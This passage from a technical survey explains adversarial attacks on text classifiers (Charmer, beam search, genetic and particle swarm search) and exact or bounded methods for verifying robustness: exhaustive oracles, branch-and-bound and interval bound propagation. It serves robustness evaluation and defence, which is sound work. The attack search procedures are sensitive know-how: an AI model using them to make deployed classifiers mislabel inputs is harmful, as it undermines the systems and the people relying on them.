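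Charmer, an attack by Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, does without gradients and saves queries by narrowing down the positions first. It allows insertions, deletions and replacements, so a text of n characters has 2n + 1 places to edit, one for each character and one for each gap. "Hello" has 11. The search repeats four steps:

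1. Put a space in each place in turn, or delete the character if it is already a space, and record the loss.
2. Keep the few places where the loss was highest.
3. Try every character of the alphabet, and deletion, in those places.
4. Move to the text with the highest loss, and stop if the model mislabels it.

The longest news texts used to test Charmer have 844 characters, and so 1,689 places to edit. With an alphabet of 100, testing every single edit would take about 170,000 queries per step, while keeping only 20 places would reduce this to about 3,700. Unlike ordinary word-importance ranking, Charmer measures the places again after every edit.

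Against BERT on news texts, Charmer had a 98.5% success rate, averaging 3.7 edits and 8.7 seconds per text. An earlier greedy character attack had a 90.0% success rate, averaging 6.3 edits and 49.5 seconds. Charmer can still miss a counterexample because the effect of inserting a space may differ from the effect of another character in the same place, or because the useful edits only work in combination.

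### From success rate to adversarial accuracy

Most of these papers report an attack success rate. If the rate covers only correctly labelled inputs, it converts as follows:

adversarial accuracy = nominal accuracy × (1 − success rate).

Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, to a nominal accuracy of 77.30% on film reviews. TextFooler reduced its accuracy to 2.23%, a success rate of 97.1%. A word-swapping version of HotFlip with stricter constraints reduced it from 77.30% to 64.57%, a success rate of 16.5%.

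The formula fails if the paper calculates the success rate over all inputs. With a nominal accuracy of 80% and a success rate of 30%, adversarial accuracy is 56% if the rate covers only correctly labelled inputs. It is 50% if the rate counts new errors as a share of all inputs, and 70% if it also counts inputs that the model got wrong from the start. An evaluator who has the results for each input can avoid the problem by counting the inputs that the model still labels correctly after the attack.

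### Beam search over deleted words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced the search that Welbl and colleagues later used for deletions. They wanted the shortest input on which a model would keep its prediction. Their program measures the importance of word xᵢ by how far the model's confidence in its original prediction ŷ falls without it,

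g(xᵢ) = P(ŷ | x) − P(ŷ | x without xᵢ),

and repeatedly removes the least important word for as long as the prediction stays the same. They approximate g with a gradient, so one forward and one backward pass rank all the words, and they found that this selected the same words as exact scoring.

To find still shorter inputs, they added a beam of width 5, which lets the program remove any of the five least important words. On SNLI, where they shortened only the hypothesis, the shortened hypotheses averaged 1.5 words. In a reading-comprehension example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model still gave the correct answer, while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

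Welbl and colleagues adapted the search to look for any deletion from the premise that raised the model's confidence, using a beam of width 10. They report that the search needs at most b · L forward passes, where b is the beam width and L is the number of words in the text. For their longest sequences, which had 48 words, that is 480 passes, whereas checking every possible deletion would take 2⁴⁸. The formula fits a search that ranks deletions by gradient, because scoring each one exactly would take many more passes. On 300 SNLI examples, the search took 505 seconds, compared with 2 seconds to measure nominal accuracy.

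### A counterexample that beam search misses

An invented example shows how such a search fails. A premise has four words, A, B, C and D, and at most two of them may be deleted. The specification requires that no deletion raise the model's confidence above its original 0.80.

| Deleted words | Confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| A | 0.70 |
| B | 0.72 |
| C | 0.79 |
| D | 0.78 |
| A and B | 0.90 |
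| Any other pair | below 0.80 |

A beam search of width 2 first tries the four single deletions. None of them violates the specification, so it keeps the two with the highest confidence, C and D. It then deletes one more word from each of those texts. This produces every pair of deletions except A and B, all with confidence below 0.80. The search finds no counterexample, so the input counts as a success.

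The perturbation set has only 11 members: the original, four single deletions and six pairs. The search tested ten of them but missed the only counterexample, because deleting A alone and deleting B alone each seemed to lead away from a failure.

A beam of width 3 would have kept B as well, tried deleting A from that text, and found the violation. When two words may be deleted from a text of n words, a width of n − 1 is always enough, because the beam discards only one of the n single deletions and so keeps at least one from any violating pair. A width of n − 2 can fail, because the two deletions that matter may have the lowest scores. For example, a beam of width 10 can miss a counterexample in a premise of 12 words, even when only two deletions are allowed. No fixed width is therefore enough for all texts.

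Longer deletions make this much worse. Suppose the only counterexample in a 12-word premise deletes six words. To reach it, beam search must keep at least one of the six five-word deletions that lead to it. There are 792 ways to delete five words, and if those six have the lowest scores, the beam must be at least 787 wide to keep one of them. A search that wide tests a large part of the perturbation set, which has 4,096 members.

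These are worst cases, and trained networks may rarely behave this way. But when a search fails, we can't tell whether no attack exists or the beam dropped it. A fast algorithm probably can't avoid this problem in every case. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite an earlier result that finding text attacks is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks.

### What submodularity would guarantee

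Greedy search does have a guarantee for one class of scores. Let f(S) be the rise in the score after making the set of changes S, with f = 0 for no changes. The function is monotone if adding a change never lowers it. It is submodular if each change helps less, or at least no more, when others are already in place:

f(S ∪ {w}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {w}) − f(T) whenever S is part of T and w is not in T.

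Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that, if both conditions hold, r greedy steps achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest rise that any r changes can produce. At each step, making all r changes in the best set would close the remaining gap to the optimum. Because returns diminish, one of those changes would close at least 1/r of that gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After r steps, at most (1 − 1/r)^r of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e of it.

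The guarantee is about how much greedy search raises the score, whereas adversarial accuracy depends on whether the label changes. Suppose a two-label model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90. The score starts at 0.10 and must rise by more than 0.40 to change the label. If the best allowed changes would raise it by 0.50, the theorem guarantees only that greedy search will raise it by at least about 0.32. Greedy search can therefore miss the counterexample even though the theorem applies.

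The theorem is more useful when greedy search fails to change the label. If the search raised the score by only 0.20, no set of r changes could raise it by more than 0.20/0.63, or about 0.32, and this would prove the label safe. But someone would first have to show that the model's score is monotone and submodular, and there is no reason to assume this of an ordinary network. The four-word example breaks both conditions, because deleting B from the full premise lowers the confidence by 0.08, while deleting it after A raises it by 0.20.

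Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, may be approximately submodular, but they give no bound. In their experiments, greedy search did almost as well as wider beams. A submodular score would explain this, but so would both searches missing the same counterexamples.

### How much the choice of search matters

Yoo and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the search method from that of the perturbation set, because earlier papers had often changed both at once. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on 1,000 Yelp reviews, 1,000 SNLI inputs and 500 of the shorter MR film reviews. They ran every search with the same three sources of substitutes: GloVe word vectors adjusted to favour synonyms, the dictionary database WordNet, and HowNet, a database that describes words by basic units of meaning. Each word could change at most once, and queries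 were unlimited.

These are their results for BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Search | GloVe | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
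| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

The perturbation set affected the success rate far more than the search algorithm did. With GloVe substitutions, replacing greedy search with particle swarm search raised the success rate by 7.7 percentage points and took 25 times as many queries. Replacing GloVe with HowNet, while keeping beam search at width 8, raised it by 52.9 points. For a model with a nominal accuracy of 95%, greedy and particle swarm search with GloVe would give adversarial accuracies of about 57% and 50%, while beam search with HowNet would give about 4%. The GloVe experiments also required each new word's vector to be close to the original word's, and the HowNet experiments did not, so the source of the words may not explain the whole difference.

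The choice of search method still matters when estimating robust accuracy. On Yelp with GloVe, particle swarm search found counterexamples for at least 45 of the 1,000 reviews on which the width-8 beam had found none. The beam's score was therefore too high by at least that much, and particle swarm search may have missed counterexamples for other reviews.

On short texts, the searches had nearly the same success rates. For BERT on MR with GloVe, greedy search succeeded on 20.6% of inputs, and the width-8 beam, genetic search and particle swarm search each succeeded on 21.8%. The agreement between such different methods is reassuring, but they all follow the same score, so they could all miss a counterexample like the pair A and B.

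Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and word-importance ranking for longer ones. The second recommendation suits people who need many adversarial examples quickly, for instance to train on, but not people who publish a robustness score. Yoo and colleagues also average their query counts over successful attacks only. A failed search usually has to run to the end, so testing a robust model can take far more queries than these averages.

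*BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) found a similar pattern on MR. Widening the beam from 1 to 10 raised the success rate against BERT from 89.0% to 92.6%, and the average number of queries from 101 to 516. Keeping the width at 1 and letting BERT propose substitutes alongside the word vectors raised the success rate to 95.3%, with an average of only 140 queries. The Charmer paper gives a more extreme case. Against spelling correctors, a character attack succeeded 0.96% of the time under strict rules about which typos it could make, and 98.09% of the time after one rule was relaxed.

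### Recent attacks and success rates near 100%

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) extends Zhu and colleagues' method. At each word, the search can now delete the word or leave it unchanged, as well as replace it with a candidate from a language model. It can also rank the words with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of the text. This ranking takes 500 queries per text before the search changes anything. The search continues until it has several successes, usually ten, and returns the one closest in meaning to the original. An evaluator who only wants to measure adversarial accuracy could stop at the first valid success.

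The abstract gives a success rate of over 99%, but the rate across all the tasks and models is 97.16%. The lowest rate is 80%, for BERT on detecting rumours in Twitter threads. On the same task, the attack succeeded 87% of the time against an adversarially trained RoBERTa model, though two older attacks in the same comparison ranked the two models the other way round. These rates don't establish which model is more robust, because the search was tuned separately for each. It used a beam of width 10 with 10 candidates per word against BERT, and width 20 with 40 candidates against RoBERTa. Separate tuning is still a sensible way to find the most counterexamples.

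Attacks from 2026 still build on these ideas. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* uses an evolutionary search. The attacks that *LBA* tests have access only to the predicted label, so they cannot use a confidence score to judge which failed attempts came close to changing it.

An attack success rate near 100% is strong evidence that robust accuracy is low, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the model on it. If nominal accuracy is 90% and an attack succeeds on 99% of the correctly labelled inputs, robust accuracy on that perturbation set is at most 0.9%, however crude the search was. If the attack succeeds on only 10%, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 81%.

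A high success rate doesn't show that a search is thorough. When nearly every input has many counterexamples, even a weak search finds one, but the same search may miss most of the rare counterexamples in a more robust model. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) give an example in *TextGrad*, using BERT on film reviews. Training the model on TextFooler's examples reduced TextFooler's success rate from 82.8% to 43.6%, but it reduced the success rate of TextGrad, their gradient-based attack, only from 93.5% to 81.8%. The two attacks draw their substitutes from different sources, so the search accounts for only part of the difference between their results. Even so, an evaluator should not test a model only with the attack that its developers used in training.

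## Checking every allowed change

When a search finds nothing, a counterexample may still exist. The exhaustive oracle settles the question by running the model on every member of the perturbation set. For each test example, the program takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the original text, and record a failure if the label is wrong.
2. Generate the next allowed version of the text, run the model on it and check the specification.
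3. If the version is a counterexample, record a failure and stop.
4. Otherwise return to step 2. Record a success once no versions are left.

Robust accuracy is the share of successes. The program needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model the evaluator can run, including one whose parameters are secret. It depends on the generator producing every allowed version. If a bug leaves some out, the score can be too high, and the results will not show the error. A simple safeguard is to compare the number of generated versions with the number calculated from a formula.

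Exhaustive search is possible for text because a finite alphabet and a limit on length allow only finitely many versions. If pixel brightness is a real number, an image has infinitely many versions within any nonzero distance of the original, and testing a grid of them leaves those between the grid points unchecked. Rounding brightness to whole steps makes the set finite, but there can still be too many versions to check. If each pixel of a 28 × 28 image may stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ versions, or about 10³⁷⁴.

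Rounding depends on the hardware, so the oracle's result holds only for the program that ran. Another machine may choose a different label when two are nearly tied. The organisers of an annual contest for verifiers face the same difficulty when they check counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). They fix the software version and the type of processor, which makes borderline results reproducible but still specific to that set-up. An evaluator should therefore run the oracle on the version of the model that people will use.

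### Counting the versions

Suppose a text has W words and word i has Tᵢ permitted substitutes. Without a budget, there are Tᵢ + 1 choices at each position, counting the original word, so the perturbation set has

(T₁ + 1)(T₂ + 1) … (T_W + 1)

members. If every word has T substitutes, this is (T + 1)^W.

With a budget of δ changes, a version with exactly k changes requires choosing k of the W positions and then one of T substitutes at each. Writing C(W, k) for the number of ways to choose the positions, the total is

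Σ C(W, k) · Tᵏ, summed from k = 0 to δ.

When words have different numbers of substitutes, with Tᵢ for word i, the number of versions with exactly k changes is the coefficient of zᵏ in the product (1 + T₁z)(1 + T₂z) … (1 + T_Wz).

Each word in a text of L words can be either kept or deleted, which gives 2^L versions, including the original and the empty text. The number of distinct texts can be slightly smaller, because deleting either "very" from "very very good" leaves the same words.

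Take the sentence "a slow but funny film". Let "slow" change to "sluggish" or "unhurried", "funny" to "amusing" or "comic", and "film" to "movie", while "a" and "but" stay fixed. Then

(1 + 2z)(1 + 2z)(1 + z) = 1 + 5z + 8z² + 4z³.

Besides the original, there are five versions with one change, eight with two and four with three. The perturbation set therefore has 6 members for a budget of one change, 14 for two and 18 for three. The last figure equals 3 × 3 × 2, the size of the set without a budget. If the evaluator allows deletions instead, the five words give 2⁵ = 32 versions.

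### How large the sets become

Huang and colleagues report the largest perturbation set for any test example in two datasets, SST (sentences from film reviews) and AG News (short news texts).

| Allowed changes | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, SST | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| Keyboard typos, SST | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| Keyboard typos, AG News | 722 | 260,282 | – |

Their typo rule gives each character one possible replacement, so T = 1. The SST figures match the formula exactly for a text with 205 replaceable characters, and the AG News figures fit a text with 721. Allowing a third typo in the AG News text would raise the total to about 62 million, and Huang and colleagues found the oracle infeasible on AG News beyond two typos. On SST, they could not run it for four typos or for six synonyms.

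These are worst cases. The program stops at the first counterexample, so it often finishes early, and a fragile model usually takes fewer runs to test than a robust one. If c of the M versions are counterexamples and the program tries the versions in random order, it needs (M + 1)/(c + 1) runs on average to find one. With 1,436,026 versions, that is about 1,400 runs if 1,000 of them are counterexamples and about 718,000 if only one is. If there are none, the program must make all 1,436,026 runs.

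Allowing any insertion, deletion or replacement makes the sets much larger. A text of n characters has 2n + 1 places to edit, so an alphabet of A characters gives (2n + 1)A single edits, though a few of them produce the same text. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) allows one such edit and reports up to 33,742 versions of a text on SST-2, a two-label form of SST, and up to 85,686 on AG News.

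They ran the full check on classifiers with a single convolutional layer, using one A100 graphics processor. The average time depended on the dataset and the model:

| Dataset | Seconds per text, one edit |
|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.3 to 4.2 |
| AG News | 15 to 29 |
| IMDB | 130 to 262 |
| Fake-News | 972 to 1,224 |

At these speeds, checking 1,000 AG News texts takes between four and eight hours. Checking Fake-News was so slow that the researchers tested only 50 texts. Checking every combination of two edits took too long on every dataset. For the SST-2 text with 33,742 versions, allowing two edits would give roughly half the square of that number, or about 570 million versions.

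In this setting, IBP was no faster than the oracle. Huang and colleagues' form of IBP requires a pass through the first layers for every version of the text with one change, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues had to do this for tens of thousands of edits. On one AG News model, IBP took 16.8 seconds per text and the oracle took 16.2. When the oracle is as fast as IBP, it is the better choice because it gives the exact answer.

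Without a budget, enumeration soon becomes impossible. The film reviews that Jia and colleagues tested have up to 10²⁷¹ versions each. The median review has 10³¹, which would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to check at a million forward passes a second. A review with only 52 changeable words, each with three substitutes, already has more than 10³¹ versions.

An evaluator can also make the perturbation set small enough for the oracle to finish. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, combined several kinds of change and reported exhaustive accuracy, their term for robust accuracy found by enumeration. Deleting up to four stop words (common words such as "the" and "is") and replacing up to two words with synonyms gives at most 68,002 versions of a 56-word text. Allowing up to four deleted characters and one keyboard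 typo gives 20,252,321,116 versions of a 300-character text.

For their character-level tests on AG News, Zhang and colleagues therefore allowed changes only in the first 30 or 35 characters. The resulting scores are exact for those changes but only upper bounds for changes anywhere in the text, since a later change could still cause a misclassification.

### Stopping the oracle early

Deleting words from a 48-word premise can produce 2⁴⁸ versions, about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, so Welbl and colleagues limited their oracle to 200,000 forward passes per example. Checking 300 examples still took 45,674 seconds, nearly 13 hours, with the program stopping at the first violation. IBP took 3 seconds. If every example had used all 200,000 passes, the oracle would have made about 1,300 passes a second, and at that speed checking every version of a 48-word premise would take about 6,800 years.

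A limit of 200,000 passes is enough for any premise of up to 17 words, which has at most 131,072 versions. For longer premises, the program may stop before finding a counterexample or trying every version. The score then depends on how the evaluator counts these unfinished examples.

Suppose a model labels 210 of 300 examples correctly. The oracle finds counterexamples for 120 of them, finishes without finding any for 60, and runs out of passes on the remaining 30. If the evaluator counts the unfinished examples as failures, the score is 60/300, or 20%. Robust accuracy can't be lower than this, because the oracle checked those 60 examples completely. If the evaluator counts the unfinished examples as successes, the score is 90/300, or 30%, and robust accuracy can't be higher. This second score is an adversarial accuracy, because the truncated oracle, like other searches, can miss counterexamples.

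Leaving out the unfinished examples gives 60/270, or 22%, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound for the full test set. The remaining examples may be easier or harder than the full set, depending on how length affects robustness. A published score from a truncated oracle should therefore come with the number of unfinished examples and how the evaluator counted them.

The order in which the program checks versions affects the result only if it stops early. Starting with versions that a beam search ranks highly should reveal more counterexamples within the limit and lower the upper bound. Starting with the smallest changes lets the program give an exact answer for a smaller budget even if it can't finish the full set. For example, a 48-word premise has 18,473 versions with at most three deletions and 213,053 with at most four, so 200,000 passes are enough to check every version for a budget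 of three deletions but not four.

### Why short inputs may not represent long ones

Welbl and colleagues also ran a complete oracle, but only on SNLI examples of up to 12 words, which have at most 4,096 versions each. The results are exact for those examples. Results for longer examples may be higher or lower, depending on the kind of change.

When any number of words may be deleted, a longer text has more chances to contain a counterexample. Welbl and colleagues found short inputs easier to verify. Their model trained on examples from a beam search scored 32.1% against that search on short inputs and 23.8% on the full test set.

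With a budget of one character, the pattern reverses. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the AG News texts that passed the full check averaged 248 characters, while those that failed averaged 221. On SST-2 the averages were 110 and 93. They suggest that changing one character tends to alter the meaning of a long text less than that of a short one. A longer text has more versions, but each differs from the original by a smaller share of its characters.

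Short inputs can also make a search look more reliable than it is. On the short SNLI inputs, the beam search missed few of the counterexamples that the oracle found, and Welbl and colleagues suggest that a beam can cover a small set better. The same beam of width 10 covers a much smaller fraction of 2⁴⁸ versions than of 4,096, so it may miss more counterexamples on long inputs.

### Saving work without losing exactness

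Enumeration is unnecessary for some models. For example, a two-label model might add up a separate score for each word and predict the label from the total. If higher totals favor the correct label, the worst version uses the lowest-scoring allowed word at each position. For 20 words with five substitutes each, the program can find it by looking up 120 scores instead of testing 3.7 × 10¹⁵ texts. Neural networks generally combine words in more complicated ways, so this shortcut doesn't apply to them.

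Caching helps with models such as LSTMs, which read text from left to right. Versions that begin with the same words produce the same internal state up to the first difference, so the program can save that state and continue from it. In the 20-word example, running every version from the beginning would take 20 × 6²⁰ word-reading steps, while reusing saved states would take about 1.2 × 6²⁰. This is about 17 times faster, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the length of the text.

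When a perturbation set is too large to enumerate, a verifier can group many states together and compute only bounds on each group at every step. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni use this approach to certify LSTMs in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*. Like IBP, it is incomplete, so it can fail to certify an input even when no allowed change alters the model's prediction.

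### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound combines such proofs with enumeration and can remain exact. The program first tries to prove the whole perturbation set safe. If that fails, the program splits the set into parts and tries to prove each part safe. A successful proof removes a whole part from the search. When a part contains only one text, the program runs the model on it.

Here is an invented run on "a slow but funny film", whose correct label is positive. The margin is the positive logit minus the negative one, so a part is safe if the lower limit on its margin is above zero.

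| Part of the set | Texts | Lower limit on margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All versions | 18 | −0.30 | Split on the second word |
| "slow" | 6 | 0.40 | Safe |
| "unhurried" | 6 | 0.20 | Safe |
| "sluggish" | 6 | −0.10 | Split on the fourth word |
| "sluggish" and "funny" | 2 | 0.30 | Safe |
| "sluggish" and "amusing" | 2 | 0.10 | Safe |
| "sluggish" and "comic" | 2 | −0.05 | Run the model on both texts |

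If the model labels the last two texts correctly, the example is robust. Counting two passes for each limit, the method used 16 passes, only two fewer than the 18 needed for enumeration. In a 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word, however, one proof with a single word fixed would cover 6 × 10¹⁴ texts.

Most current verifiers split the problem into cases based on the network's units instead of the text. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard approach for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If the limits on a ReLU's input allow both positive and negative values, the verifier considers the two cases separately. In each case the ReLU is linear, which tightens the limits in later layers. When the limits rule out a violation,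 the verifier discards that case without splitting it further.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains that splitting ReLUs is preferred because splitting the inputs can produce a number of parts that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which is impractical for images. The paper's method changes the order in which the verifier visits the parts. As with enumeration, a good order can help the verifier find a counterexample sooner, but a proof still has to cover every part.

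ReLU splitting usually works on a continuous region around the allowed versions of a text. Because of the embedding gap, a counterexample in that region may be a point that no sentence produces. To get an exact answer for text, a verifier must either restrict the input to the allowed texts or split by word until each remaining part is proved safe or contains only one text. The competition's one language benchmark, safeNLP, uses boxes around embedded sentences, built from the robot questions and medical queries of Casadio and colleagues. Ladner and colleagues give verifiers 20 seconds for each of 1,080 boxes. The networks have 30 inputs, 128 hidden units and about 4,000 parameters.

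Even with good pruning, the worst case remains exponential. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that verifying neural networks is NP-hard and that the number of parts can grow exponentially. One of the competition's benchmarks uses two vision transformers that classify images. Because such networks are hard to verify, the benchmark's designers gave these models only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

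*BEAVER* (2025) applies branch-and-bound to the possible responses a text-generating language model can give to one prompt. It computes lower and upper limits on the probability that a response meets a given requirement. The program keeps a tree of partial responses and repeatedly extends the most probable one. Unfinished responses count as failures for the lower limit and as successes for the upper one. For example, if finished responses that meet the requirement have a total probability of 0.70 and those that break it have 0.05, unfinished responses have the remaining 0.25, and the limits are 0.70 and 0.95. The limits are valid after every step, so the evaluator can stop at any time.

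## Proving robustness by bounding the model's output

A verifier can cover every allowed version of a text in one calculation, even for a film review that can have 10³¹ of them, because it works with ranges of numbers instead of individual texts. The calculation ends with a range for the margin, which with more than two labels is the correct label's logit minus the largest other logit. As in branch-and-bound, a lower limit above zero proves the example safe. The methods in this section are deterministic, so their certificates don't depend on random samples.

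### Interval bound propagation

For the word at position i and coordinate j of its vector, Jia and colleagues take the limits

ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over every allowed word w in S(x, i),

where φ(w) is the vector for w. These limits describe the smallest box, with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, that contains all the allowed words at that position. IBP then carries the limits through the network one operation at a time, using these rules:

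| Operation | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Affine layer (fixed weights plus a constant) | Lower limits for inputs with positive weights, upper limits for negative ones | The reverse |
| ReLU(x) | ReLU(ℓ) | ReLU(u) |
| Product x · y | Smallest of the four products of end points | Largest of the four |
| Softmax weight of item c | exp(ℓ_c) / (exp(ℓ_c) + Σ exp(uⱼ)), summed over j ≠ c | exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ)), summed over j ≠ c |

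The ReLU rule works for any function that never decreases. If x lies between −1 and 2 and y between 3 and 4, multiplying each limit of x by each limit of y gives −3, −4, 6 and 8, so xy lies between −4 and 8. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If one word's score lies between 1 and 2 and the only other score lies between 0 and 1, the first word's weight lies between 0.50 and 0.88. Jia and colleagues added the product and softmax rules to earlier work on images because LSTMs multiply values and attention layers use both multiplication and softmax.

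An invented network classifies the two-word text "good plot", whose correct label is positive. "Good" may change to "fine" and "plot" to "story". The word vectors are (1.0, 0.4) for "good", (0.6, 0.2) for "fine", (0.1, 0.5) for "plot" and (0.3, 0.3) for "story". The network adds the two word vectors to get (s₁, s₂), then computes h₁ = ReLU(2s₁ − s₂) and h₂ = ReLU(s₂ − s₁). The positive logit is h₁ and the negative logit is 2h₂.

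| Value | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| First word, both coordinates | 0.6 and 0.2 | 1.0 and 0.4 |
| Second word, both coordinates | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.5 |
| s₁ | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| s₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2s₁ − s₂ | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| s₂ − s₁ | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Positive logit, h₁ | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Negative logit, 2h₂ | 0 | 0.4 |
| Margin | 0.1 | 2.1 |

For the final test, Huang and colleagues set the correct label's logit to its lower limit and every other logit to its upper limit. Here the worst-case margin is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which is positive, so the example is certified.

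The four possible texts have margins of 1.3, 1.9, 0.7 and 1.3, so the true worst case is 0.7, for "fine plot". The limit of 0.1 is lower because it combines s₁ = 0.7, which requires "fine", with s₂ = 0.9, which requires "good", and no text produces both values. If the positive logit were 0.3 lower throughout, the worst margin would be 0.4 and the text would still be safe, but IBP would return −0.2 and the proof would fail.

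With such boxes, bounding the output takes about as much computation as two forward passes, one for each set of limits, however many versions there are. For the film-review network that Jia and colleagues trained to be robust, computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds. Running the genetic attack on the same reviews, with a population of 60 and 40 rounds, took over 3 hours.

### How false alarms arise

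A smaller example isolates the source of the error. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and two separate units that both compute ReLU(x). The margin is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5,

which is always 0.5. IBP gives each unit the range 0 to 1. It then subtracts the ranges as though one unit could be 0 while the other was 1, which gives −1 to 1 for the difference and −0.5 to 1.5 for the margin. The lower limit is negative, so the verifier doesn't certify an input that is perfectly robust. Splitting the input range into quarters, as a branch-and-bound verifier might, would fix this. In each quarter the two units can differ by at most 0.25, so the margin's lower limit is 0.25.

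Units in real networks are rarely identical, but they share inputs, so their values move together, which separate ranges can't express. The error grows with depth. Suppose every unit adds up 100 inputs with weights of either 0.1 or −0.1. IBP calculates each range as if all 100 inputs could change in the most harmful direction at once, so the ranges become ten times wider at each layer. If the changes were independent, their effects would mostly cancel, and a typical change in the output would be no larger than the changes in the inputs.

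The first box can also fit poorly, because a few word vectors may lie along a diagonal and leave most of the box empty. Jia and colleagues therefore pass each word vector through a trainable layer and draw the box around the results. The box is still exact for each word, since the program can run every allowed word through the layer separately. Without the layer, or with the box drawn before it, their convolutional network never exceeded 52.2% verified accuracy on development reviews, compared with 72.5% for the full method. Casadio and colleagues, who work with sentence embeddings, instead rotate the box so that it fits the points more closely.

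### A simplex for a limited number of changes

A box allows every word to change at once. This suits Jia and colleagues' perturbation sets, which don't limit the number of changed words, but if an evaluator allows only two or three typos, the box includes many texts that the evaluator has ruled out. Huang and colleagues replace the box with a simplex, a shape whose corners represent the original text and its single-change versions.

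Let x stand for the vectors of the original text and pₘ for those of the m-th version with one change. For a budget of one, the region is the smallest shape without dents (the convex hull) that contains x and all the pₘ. For a budget of δ, they move every corner except x to δ times its original distance from x:

zₘ = x + δ(pₘ − x).

This larger shape contains every text with up to δ substitutions. To see why, take a text x′ with k changes at different positions, where k ≤ δ. Its difference from x is the sum of the k single differences, so

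x′ = (1 − k/δ) x + (1/δ) Σ zₘ, summed over those k changes.

The coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1, so x′ is a weighted average of the corners and lies inside the shape. The program runs each corner through the first layer and takes the smallest and largest value of each unit, so it doesn't have to construct the shape. These bounds are valid if the layer is affine and its activation function never decreases. Ordinary IBP handles the remaining layers.

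Suppose a first-layer unit adds up contributions from 20 words. The best substitute for one word raises the total by 0.5, and the best substitute for each of the other 19 raises it by 0.1. A box allows a rise of 2.4, the sum of all 20 increases. With a budget of two word changes, the simplex allows a rise of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, but two real changes can raise the total by at most 0.6. The simplex bound is looser because it allows the most harmful single change to be doubled.

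With a budget of five, the simplex allows 2.5, which is worse than the box. An evaluator can apply both and keep the tighter limits, since each is valid. For an affine first layer, an evaluator can also easily compute the exact limit before the activation function by adding up the δ most harmful changes at different positions.

### Bounding attention when words are deleted

Deleting a word changes the number of words, so a box around each position is not enough. It also changes the attention weights. For each word of one sentence, the model that Welbl and colleagues verify computes a weighted average of the word vectors in the other sentence. Softmax makes the weights add up to 1. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first word is deleted, the other two keep their ratio and become 0.6 and 0.4.

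The general softmax and product rules give loose bounds on such averages because they do not account for the weights adding up to 1. In the softmax example above, the first weight lies between 0.50 and 0.88 and the second between 0.12 and 0.50. If both words have the value 1, their weighted average must be 1, but IBP returns a range of 0.62 to 1.38.

Welbl and colleagues use the simpler fact that a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged, whatever the weights are. For each coordinate, they take the minimum and maximum over all the words that might remain. If three words have the values 2, 1 and −1, the average stays between −1 and 2 after any deletion. These bounds are quick to compute and always valid, but they ignore the attention weights, so a word that receives almost no attention can still set a bound.

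The model also adds up one vector for each word of the shortened sentence. All the entries are positive, because the layer that produces them uses softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Removing words can therefore only lower the sum. If the full sum is v and the entries for the individual words are gᵣ, then after any deletion that leaves at least one word, the sum lies between

min gᵣ and v − min gᵣ.

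Keeping only the word with the smallest entry gives the lower limit, and deleting only that word gives the upper limit. With entries of 0.5, 1.2 and 0.8, the full sum is 2.5 and the limits are 0.5 and 2.0. The limits don't need to include the full sum, because it belongs to the original text, whose confidence can't exceed itself.

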